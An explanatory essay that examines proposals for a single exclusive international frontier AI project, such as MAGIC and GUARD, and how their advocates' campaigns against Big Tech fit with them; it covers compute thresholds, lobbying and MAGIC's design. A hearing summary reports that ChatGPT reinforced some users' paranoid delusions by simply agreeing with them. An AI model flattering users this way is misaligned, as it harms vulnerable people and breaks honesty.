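# Proposals for a single joint frontier AI project and their advocates' opposition to Big Tech

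## Frontier AI, its few developers and the idea of one joint project

Some campaigners on the dangers of advanced AI want governments to assign its development to one international project and ban everyone else from attempting it. Several of them also complain that a handful of companies already control the technology. These positions seem to conflict, since a single project would leave even fewer developers.

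### Training, compute and the frontier

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A single frontier system can write software, explain a contract and work through a mathematical proof, whereas older AI systems did one job each, such as playing chess or reading number plates. The best system of 2023 is no longer at the frontier. Superintelligence is a more advanced stage, at which AI would exceed humans across essentially all intellectual tasks. People who want to forbid frontier development outside one project mostly fear superintelligence, and worry much less about the chatbots already on sale.

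Each of these systems is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers train a system by adjusting its weights a little at a time to bring its outputs closer to what they want. They first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and later to give correct answers and finish tasks. Running the finished system for users is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Researchers measure the compute of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication.

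Training compute has grown very fast. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and its GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives these figures and describes another ten-thousandfold increase by 2030 as possible. The data centre for such a run would draw five gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people, and require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

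Because training runs are so large, governments can regulate them by size. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule, licence or ban applies. Developers know the size of a run before it starts. Regulating by what a system can do would be more direct, but people often find that out only after training, or even after release. In 2024 the usual threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Belfield concedes that thresholds become much less useful if better algorithms let developers get more capability from less compute.

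The cost of training also keeps the number of developers small. Unlike inference, whose cost rises with the number of users, a training run costs the same however many people use the model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the leading run would cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028, on a cluster of chips whose price would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A developer's total budget is larger because it also covers experiments and serving customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to *Leading AI companies*, a page by the research group Epoch AI.

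### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
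| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap so much that outsiders cannot be sure which had more. A developer with a million of these chips could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The numbers will have risen a good deal since. OpenAI's compute grew roughly 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, and the company committed to spending about $50 billion on more in 2026.

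Listing developers by compute leaves out some whose systems are nearly as good. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models on a common index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six developers had a model above 50 points in mid-July, whereas only Anthropic and OpenAI had one in early June. The four newcomers were SpaceXAI, Meta and two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third overall, three points behind the top model. Google was not among the six, but by November the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A fair list of frontier developers for late 2026 therefore has about seven names, with those three in front.

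The division between countries is more unequal. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. A year earlier, Abecassis and colleagues gave 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union, but they used a count of AI supercomputers, so the two estimates don't show that China's share has fallen. Smuggling also makes any figure for China uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025.

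A country with perhaps a tenth of the compute had two of the six developers on July's list. Developers need compute to reach the frontier, but the amount they have doesn't determine their rank there, which is a problem for any plan to police the frontier by counting chips. Some of these models also spread beyond their developers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

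### Three things that "concentration" can mean

Competition authorities worry about market concentration, where a few firms hold most of an industry's sales, chips, data or talent. AI is highly concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. The frontier developers are a slightly different group. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, partly from those five firms.

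Market concentration may not last. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four possible futures, which depend on whether rival models become interchangeable and whether entry stays expensive. In one, each generation of models needs more capital than the last, which leaves AI to Big Tech, the few largest technology companies. In another, costs fall sharply and models sell like generic drugs.

The number of developers at the frontier is a separate matter, and more is not clearly better. During the eight days of launches in July 2026, near-frontier performance became two to three times cheaper. A competition authority would welcome that, but someone who fears that a developer will lose control of its own system would see four more places where it could happen.

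Power is concentrated when a few people or bodies can decide matters for everyone else without effective checks, which the number of firms does not measure. In the essay *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objects on this ground to both companies and governments. Brundage argues that because superhuman AI would expose everyone to its risks, neither a private firm seeking profit nor a single government seeking its national interest should build the most dangerous systems.

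Competition among sellers, the number of frontier developers and unchecked power can vary separately. Suppose one public laboratory trained every frontier model and licensed each of them to hundreds of competing firms on equal terms. Customers would have many sellers to choose from, but there would be only one frontier developer. Whether anyone held unchecked power would depend on details not specified here, such as who could dismiss the laboratory's director and whether anyone outside it could stop a training run.

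A measure aimed at one of these problems can make another worse. In September 2026, during a debate over slowing AI development at the largest companies, Allyn (2026) reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics said a slowdown could consolidate the power of the leading developers just as many others were trying to catch up. An exclusive project, meaning a joint project whose members forbid all frontier development outside it, is open to a stronger form of this objection because it would leave no other frontier developers.

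### CERN and the three projects that borrow its name

People who propose a joint AI project usually compare it to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research near Geneva, where physicists and engineers study the basic constituents of matter with the largest scientific instruments in the world. CERN's member states share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. Its founding convention requires it to make its results generally available and bars it from military work. CERN has no authority over physics research elsewhere. Fermilab, in Illinois, ran a rival collider for decades and used it to discover the top quark in 1995.

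CERN's cost sharing carries over well to AI because training runs are expensive, but its open science carries over badly. CERN loses nothing when a stranger reads its results, whereas a stranger who copies the weights of a dangerous system can run it, given the chips. Brundage wants the project's decisions to be open to outside scrutiny, but the plan begins with chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable thieves. One option is to divide the project's technical secrets among its staff so that no single leaker could reveal everything. These precautions have little in common with CERN's practice, but an exclusive project would depart from it much further by ruling out rivals, which CERN tolerates.

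The phrase "CERN for AI" is older than the current worry about superintelligence. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call to Gary Marcus, a professor who wanted a well-funded international laboratory for foundational research whose results the whole world would share. People have since used the name for at least three quite different institutions.

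Some proposals would make the joint project exclusive. MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium proposed in October 2023, is the clearest example. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) comes close, since it would move frontier training into one facility and let only countries that had agreed to verifiable limits on compute use import chips in quantity. GUARD, the joint laboratory in the campaign group ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), would work inside a treaty that restricts outsiders. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that frontier development may be easier to keep safe and secure when much of it happens in one international institution. It also expects fewer doubts about such an institution's legitimacy, especially if the members are democratically accountable and come from every region, which would be hard to achieve.

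Others mean a non-exclusive project, an additional public laboratory that would compete with existing developers without banning any of them. Abecassis and colleagues propose one for countries other than the United States and China. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* describes a laboratory that could train models like those already on the market and earn revenue.

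The name is also used for a laboratory that would do only safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have a great deal of compute and many of the world's leading experts, and would get access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that make them. Chatham House, the London policy institute, likewise notes that a CERN-like body studying the safety of frontier models would need privileged access to the companies' models and training data. Such a laboratory would not replace the existing developers and would depend on their willingness to cooperate.

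Only the exclusive project is in full tension with opposition to Big Tech. A campaigner who dislikes the power of a few companies can consistently support a public competitor, which adds a developer, or a safety laboratory, which takes nothing away from anyone. To support an exclusive project, the same campaigner must believe that one body under effective checks is better than seven without them, and that such checks are achievable.

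*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the version of a joint project governments might really build is a new laboratory trying to catch up, which would probably do little for safety. The author thinks pausing and merging the existing companies would do much more but probably won't happen. The author would back a merger if a credible one were on offer, and meanwhile prefers a treaty with red lines and an inspectorate.

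The boundary between exclusive and non-exclusive projects is less firm than the definitions suggest. Belfield proposes starting with a pilot project between the United States and its allies and bringing in the remaining projects in a later phase. Brundage proposes starting with a small coalition of companies and countries, and hopes for a lead so large that outsiders could not catch up even if they ignored safety altogether. Neither plan begins by banning rivals, but either could end with a single developer at the frontier.

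## What safety advocates say against the large AI companies

The tension between these positions matters only if the same people hold both, and at least one organisation clearly does. ControlAI, which proposed the joint laboratory GUARD in A Narrow Path, spent 2025 and 2026 telling lawmakers that AI companies are reckless and spend heavily to avoid regulation. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, also co-wrote the MAGIC proposal. It is less clear whether other groups hold both positions. Nearly all of the critics object mainly to the companies' behaviour and only occasionally to their size.

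### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI is a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax status that allows nonprofits to lobby. In ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then explain the danger to everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a position. ControlAI wants countries to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit dangerous capabilities such as hacking and automated AI research. Before running a system, companies would have to show that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and they would need a licence for advanced development. Countries would pass these rules at home first and then work towards a treaty.

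A ControlAI pilot in Britain won over 20 parliamentarians in less than three months. By early 2026 the number was above 110, and in March ControlAI (2026) reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, later listed more than 400 lawmakers briefed, over 125 British supporters and over 30 Canadian ones. Much of ControlAI's public reach comes from paying YouTube creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that ControlAI's own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration had drawn 1.6 million.

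Except for the YouTube figures, these counts come from the campaign itself, and they measure agreement with a fairly general position. The British supporters recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, which doesn't commit them to a joint laboratory or even to ControlAI's draft bill. Miotti told a Canadian House of Commons committee on 26 January 2026 that ControlAI had presented a bill banning superintelligence to the British prime minister's office and that the bill had not passed.

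### Racing and cutting corners on safety

Advocates make this complaint more often than any other. In August 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a ControlAI post written with Miotti, attacked OpenAI for reportedly dismantling its Preparedness team, which judged whether the company's models had become too dangerous. The Financial Times reported the move just after OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its models. The post's charge depends on that report being right.

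Miotti made a broader version of the argument around the time A Narrow Path was released, in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He doubted that the companies had any real plan for controlling superintelligence. He said they seemed to set aside part of their budgets for safety research but put release first. He added that one careful company would not be enough, because nothing would stop a rival from deploying a dangerous system.

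The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, makes the same charge but puts more emphasis on products already on sale. Its chair, the physicist Max Tegmark, complained to the same Canadian committee on 2 February 2026 of "less regulation on AI than on sandwiches" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He said a health inspector who finds rats in a café's kitchen can stop it selling food, but could not stop the owner from selling an AI girlfriend to 12-year-olds instead.

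Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, gave the most concrete evidence when he testified alongside Miotti in January. ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' paranoid delusions. OpenAI had publicly said that preventing ChatGPT from simply agreeing with whatever users said was a priority, but Adler said the company did not test for this, although he had run such tests himself for less than a dollar. He said competition was a major reason, because a company that does thorough safety work risks falling behind.

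If rivalry makes companies careless, breaking a large developer into three might produce three companies that rush their work. An antitrust case would therefore not fix the problem that advocates who stress racing are criticising.

### Deciding for everyone else

A second common complaint is that private companies are risking everyone's lives without ever having asked permission. The Future of Life Institute built a campaign on this complaint in October 2025, with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support (Fortune, 2025). The institute's release includes the quotation "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

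Miotti told the Canadian committee that governments check the plans for a bridge or a nuclear power plant before anyone builds it, whereas AI companies build first and leave governments to catch up. He wanted to reverse the burden of proof. This objection would apply to a company of any size, because a small start-up would have no more right than Google to risk other people's lives.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute released in March 2026 with the support of a broad coalition, applies the principle to governments as well. It calls for decisions about AI's role in work and civic life to have democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". A joint project run by governments would also have to meet that standard.

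### Lobbying and election money

At the January hearing, Miotti said AI companies were spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the United States, and increasingly elsewhere, to "lobby against any form of regulation of AI whatsoever", and were campaigning against candidates who criticised AI. He compared them with tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them until governments intervened.

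The Future of Life Institute used similar language two weeks later. Its press release, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), announced up to $8 million of advertising, starting in five states. It also accused "Big Tech anti-regulation PACs" (political action committees, which raise money to influence elections) of spending heavily on that year's elections. The advertisements seem gentler than the press release. The passage it quotes from them is about the hands that built America and the pride people take in a day's work. The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, said the campaign "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human".

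Groups with no particular interest in superintelligence share this complaint. In April 2026 The Tech Oversight Project (2026) accused a few Big Tech executives of flooding elections with money to ban state AI laws. It spoke for a coalition that included parents and environmental groups as well as AI safety organisations.

The AI industry does put large sums into politics, but the advocates' account of this is incomplete. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Miotti's figure is therefore plausible in scale, although the $180 million went to election groups, not lobbying, and includes money from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) found that, by 6 November, AI-focused PACs on the industry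 side had spent $27.9 million on campaigning, while those run by safety advocates and populist critics of AI had spent $44.4 million. Two populist PACs opposed eleven candidates, all of whom lost.

So by the end of the campaign the companies' critics were outspending them on this measure, and the industry's election spending did not go unopposed. Miotti also exaggerated in saying that the companies oppose all regulation. Leading the Future, the main industry network, wants a single federal law to override state ones, according to Gage. The network, which is funded partly by OpenAI's president, also argues that regulation entrenches incumbents, so it is using concern about market dominance to oppose the rules that safety advocates want.

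### Profit and size

Advocates often mention money as a motive. Miotti told the Canadian committee that many people in AI privately know the danger but keep quiet to protect "a major short-term financial upside". He complained in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) that policymakers had heard only "nice stories of sky-high profitability" from AI executives. But when a committee member asked what drives the companies, he replied that he could not speak for people's motivations and did not think they should be the focus. He suggested that some might want power or short-term gain, and that others might have a misguided preference for AI over humans.

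Complaints about who ends up with the wealth are rarer. Aguirre came close to making one in February when he told the committee that the companies aim to replace human workers and that this was "the prize" behind their huge investments. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for AI's benefits to be shared broadly and opposes government bailouts for AI corporations. In a supplementary statement, the technology institute of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO called for further measures, including stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in how AI is developed.

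Safety advocates' rarest objection is to the companies' size itself. The clearest example is in the declaration, which says under the heading "No AI Monopolies" that monopolies concentrate power, stifle innovation and endanger entrepreneurship. This is one of more than thirty principles, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft was among the more than 900 people who signed the declaration. In a poll on the principles by the Future of Life Institute (2026), the two most popular were human control of AI, with 83% agreement, and protecting children from exploitation, with 77%.

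Advocates repeatedly mention that the companies are few. Aguirre spoke of "a few giant U.S. AI companies" and Miotti of "a handful of companies", but both were mostly saying who is responsible. They even welcome concentration in the chip supply chain. Miotti's essay says governments could monitor and enforce a ban partly because the industry depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the one Dutch company that builds the machines for making advanced chips. Someone who opposed market concentration on principle would want more chipmakers, which would make such a ban harder to police.

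### Bans and approvals instead of break-ups

Antitrust law lets a government break up a dominant company, block its mergers or force it to open its technology to rivals on fair terms. None of these remedies appears among the policies in ControlAI's plan, the principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* or the recommendations that Miotti and Aguirre made to the Canadian committee.

At a hearing in January, the Conservative MP Michael Barrett asked whether strengthening existing laws, including competition law, would work better than writing new ones for AI. Miotti answered that AI needed its own legislation, especially to deal with superintelligence. He later said existing law should deal with current harms by making companies liable for them.

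In February Aguirre said that the AI industry was grabbing market share as fast as it could, and Barrett asked him how to change its direction. Aguirre replied that drug companies also want as much profit as they can get, but they have to prove that their products are safe and effective before selling them. An AI company should likewise tell an outside authority what its product is for and get approval. That would constrain how a company competes without limiting how large it could grow.

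These groups' demands can still be severe. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm, and a ban on superintelligence would outlaw what several of the companies call their main goal. Miotti was still calling for that ban in September 2026, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. However, a company could meet all of these advocates' demands and still dominate the market for the AI that remained legal.

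### Who holds both positions

Some people who worry about concentrated power reject a single project. The AI Futures Project, a research group, warned in July 2026 about AI power concentrating in a few countries and companies. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommended that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, with "multiple companies across multiple countries" developing AI slowly. The table lists it with the other critics and two authors who have proposed joint projects.

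| Organisation or author | Criticism of the companies | Position on a joint project | Holds both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Racing, lobbying, imposing risk without consent | Proposed GUARD in 2024 | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | The same, and occasionally market share or monopoly | Published a proposal in 2024; recent campaigns ask for a ban and safety rules | Unclear |
| AI Futures Project | Concentrated power | Prefers several companies in several countries | No, criticism only |
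| The Tech Oversight Project | Election money | Campaigns on state AI laws, not on who builds frontier AI | No, criticism only |
| Brundage | Profit-seeking firms should not build the most dangerous systems, nor should single governments | Proposes a coalition of countries and companies | Yes, in a milder form |
| Belfield | Argues mainly from arms control, not company conduct | Proposes a pilot among allies, later widened | No, project only |

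ControlAI is the strongest case because Miotti criticised the companies and promoted *A Narrow Path* in the same interview. But the joint laboratory, GUARD, plays little part in the group's current campaign, and lawmakers could support the campaign's proposals without knowing about it. *The Direct Institutional Plan* cites *A Narrow Path* as its basis, though the national policies it lists are bans, safety requirements and licences. Miotti's three recommendations to Canada were to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, build a coalition for an international prohibition and ban its development at home.

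The Future of Life Institute is a weaker case because it published a proposal for a single facility, which does not mean it adopted the proposal as policy. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* cannot count as supporters of a joint project, because the declaration opposes AI monopolies and does not mention such a project.

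## The MAGIC proposal for one consortium with the sole right to build advanced AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set out their plan for an exclusive project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a year before ControlAI published GUARD. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition. The paper uses the term for very powerful general systems, up to and including superintelligence.

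The text is about six pages long. It proposes a consortium that is exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective, and the authors concede a weakness in each of these features.

### Why the authors want one facility

Hausenloy and colleagues think that auditing an AI system after it is finished, as some governance plans propose, would come too late because a system can gain abilities quickly during training. They point out that governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to make one first. Preventing a dangerous AI would require people to monitor training constantly and be able to abort it if dangerous abilities appeared. They conclude that one facility should have a monopoly on advanced AI development and that all other advanced work should stop.

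The argument about timing is not enough to support that last step, because inspectors with the power to halt a training run could work in seven laboratories as well as in one. The paper provides the missing support later, when it argues that safer designs carry a "safety tax" because they take longer to develop and are less attractive to sell, so competing developers will favour unsafe ones. A monopoly might remove that pressure, which inspectors would not.

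The idea had appeared in the Financial Times six months earlier, in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023). The article described a thought experiment called "The Island", in which experts work on superintelligence in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts to build it would be illegal, and nothing could leave the island for commercial use until it was provably safe. Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic, wanted a practical plan to turn the leading companies into an organisation like CERN.

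Hogarth later chaired the British government's taskforce on frontier AI. In July 2023 Miotti published a list of priorities for that taskforce, and the MAGIC paper takes its scheme of compute thresholds from that list.

### How member states would stop everyone else

The scheme has two thresholds. A developer above the lower "Frontier Threshold" would face audits, reporting duties and close monitoring by its own government. Training above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. The suggested Horizon Threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the proposal gives no figure for the Frontier Threshold.

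Member states would first order cloud-computing providers to block any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues expected this to need no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of their customers' runs for business reasons. States would check one another's compliance. To make the ban last, they would also have to track AI chips, perhaps through a "chip directory", and refuse to export chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to non-members and to members who cheated. Compute researcher Lennart Heim, whom the paper quotes, estimated that perhaps 30 organisations, and fewer than 100, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model.

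Governments could not rely on cloud providers alone to enforce the consortium's sole right, because a developer that owns its data centre does not need a cloud provider. xAI, for example, used its own Colossus supercomputer to train Grok 4, in the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Governments would therefore need to inspect data centres or control chips from the beginning.

Like Belfield, the MAGIC proposal concedes that better algorithms weaken any compute threshold, and it recommends lowering the limit over time. Since 2023, compute has become a less reliable guide to what a system can do. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In a more extreme case reported by Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B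 matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks despite being nearly 90 times smaller, because its developers carefully selected its training data.

### What a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP covers

The limit was already well below the frontier when the paper came out, since GPT-4 had taken about 21 times as much compute. GPT-4's training lasted 90 to 100 days, so at a steady pace it would have passed the limit within the first five. The open letter that Hogarth and more than 1,800 others signed in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. MAGIC's limit would have stopped anyone outside the consortium from training another GPT-4, or even a model with a tenth of its compute.

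Most of the estimates below are from Epoch AI. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that uses the same limit.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the MAGIC limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Llama 3 model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
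| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| Claude Mythos | about 10²⁷ | 1,000 |

The Mythos figure is the roughest. It comes from a comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* and assumes the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their top speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, gives a similar figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷. The number for Claude Opus 4 is also speculative. Outsiders have to estimate because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their largest models or how long they trained them. Epoch AI's estimates based on benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This uncertainty doesn't change which side of the limit the frontier models fall on.

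Applied today, the limit would stop every frontier developer, and many smaller ones, from training a new flagship model. According to the draft treaty, between 50 and 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. A run of that size has also become cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time and cost $490 million. At the same rates, a run at the MAGIC limit would cost about $1 million and take three weeks on a thousand chips. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of late 2025 could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. That is equivalent to one run at the MAGIC limit every hour and a half.

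So the ban would now have to bind far more than Heim's 30 organisations, and a lower limit would cover even more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a rapidly growing number of models or raise their thresholds. Raising them makes sense for a reporting rule aimed at the few largest models, but a ban meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of ability has to lower its limit as algorithms improve, while more organisations become able to break it.

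The training compute limits in later proposals differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals, four of which would make training illegal above a specific amount of compute: 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two, including a later plan by Miotti. The MAGIC paper predicted that the limit would fall over time, but the limit in Miotti's proposals has risen a thousandfold.

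Under MAGIC's ban, a company could keep improving a model it had trained before the ban, using runs just under the limit. The 2025 draft treaty also closes this gap by forbidding more than 10²³ FLOP of further training of older models. Its drafters accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

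### Starting from GPT-4 and stopping without proof

MAGIC's staff would try to build AI as safely as possible, without hurrying to build the most powerful systems. They would first experiment with the largest existing models (the paper's example is GPT-4). Next they would try to build a provably safe model of similar ability, using designs whose workings people can inspect and whose abilities have known limits. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

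The paper doesn't define "provably safe", and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs. One of their two examples is Cognitive Emulation, which tries to build predictably limited systems by imitating human reasoning. It was a research programme at Conjecture, the AI company where Miotti then worked. The second example separates a system's knowledge of the world from its planning and acting. Hausenloy and colleagues expect ordinary systems with more compute to outperform both, which is why they want to ban competing systems.

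They add a more general reason for hope, which is that human beings are human-level systems and have not caused human extinction. This shows that intelligence at our level need not be fatal, but it doesn't help anyone engineer a safe machine, and it doesn't apply to systems far above our level, which the authors fear most.

Safety research could be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to match GPT-4's abilities with a much smaller model of the ordinary, poorly understood kind, anyone who learned the technique could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable. Under the proposal, MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

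### One secret laboratory, or up to nine

The security measures resemble those of a nuclear weapons programme. MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet, and guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building. Scientists' work would be compartmentalised, and they would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for leaking, and non-compete clauses would keep them from joining a similar project after they left. The proposal calls for a neutral site and suggests Singapore for its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China.

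The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large secrets can be kept. This is a poor example because the main threat to MAGIC's secrets would be theft by determined foreign governments. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the American public, but Soviet intelligence had sources inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

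The MAGIC proposal concedes that secrecy and centralisation could slow safety research, because several groups trying different approaches would probably learn faster. Its fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would give up some security and control. The proposal cites Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, in support of this option.

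The network could have about seven laboratories, as many as there are frontier developers now. They would coordinate and would not need to outsell one another. By allowing this version, the proposal implies that having a single developer is less important than ending commercial competition and banning everyone outside the network from building advanced AI.

### Who could join and what they would get

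MAGIC would rest on an international treaty. The United States and China might sponsor it with an initial group of supporters, but they would have to promise early and credibly that every other country could take part. Its proponents expect this to appeal to states that cannot compete at the frontier and would otherwise have no influence over it.

Members would share the benefits in two stages. MAGIC would first build narrow systems for particular scientific problems. The paper's model is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the hope is for results as large as a cure for cancer. Once MAGIC had checked that a discovery was safe to release, it could share the discovery with every member, since adding a recipient costs almost nothing. Later, if MAGIC learned to control general-purpose systems, these could automate a large part of the economy. Members would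 divide the gains equitably, though the paper gives no formula for doing so.

The first stage gives countries less reason to join than it seems to. The authors say the ban would not cover narrow AI, and DeepMind produced AlphaFold as part of Google, so countries could expect many such discoveries without MAGIC. Automation is a much larger benefit, but it depends on a safe general-purpose system that the authors are not sure anyone can build.

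Open membership also conflicts with security, as the proposal acknowledges. It suggests broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. MAGIC would choose scientists for their expertise, after checking them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and would aim for a spread of nationalities where possible. A state could therefore enforce the ban at home without having any of its citizens working in the laboratory. According to the proposal, it would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety.

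### What the paper leaves out, and Miotti's draft treaty

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether such a ban is politically feasible or what legislation would enforce it. They outline a route to MAGIC in a few lines. The United States and a few other countries that together oversee most advanced AI development would each pass a national moratorium, and these would become the basis for a treaty and then for the consortium. The paper does not include a voting rule. It presents MAGIC as one possible scenario, which could exist alongside an auditing agency or a scientific panel like the one on climate change.

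Later the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out some of the missing legal provisions. Its fourteen-article draft sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at the same 10²⁴ FLOP. It is stricter than MAGIC's limit on training runs because states would also have to prohibit the possession and use of any system above the threshold. Read literally, the draft would have required OpenAI to switch off GPT-4. It also forbids human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need.

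The draft also sets a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, below the level of the ban. Developers who exceed it would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. GPT-2 exceeded that threshold, so the rule would cover systems far weaker than the first ChatGPT. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and any of them could leave with six months' notice.

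In the introduction, Miotti calls MAGIC a "concrete and promising proposal", but the treaty text does not mention the consortium or exempt anyone from the ban. States would only promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency, which would enforce the treaty and study how to control very powerful systems. The agency could lift the ban if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti does not explain how the agency would acquire that evidence while nobody could lawfully build or possess anything above the threshold.

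### The objection to exempting the consortium

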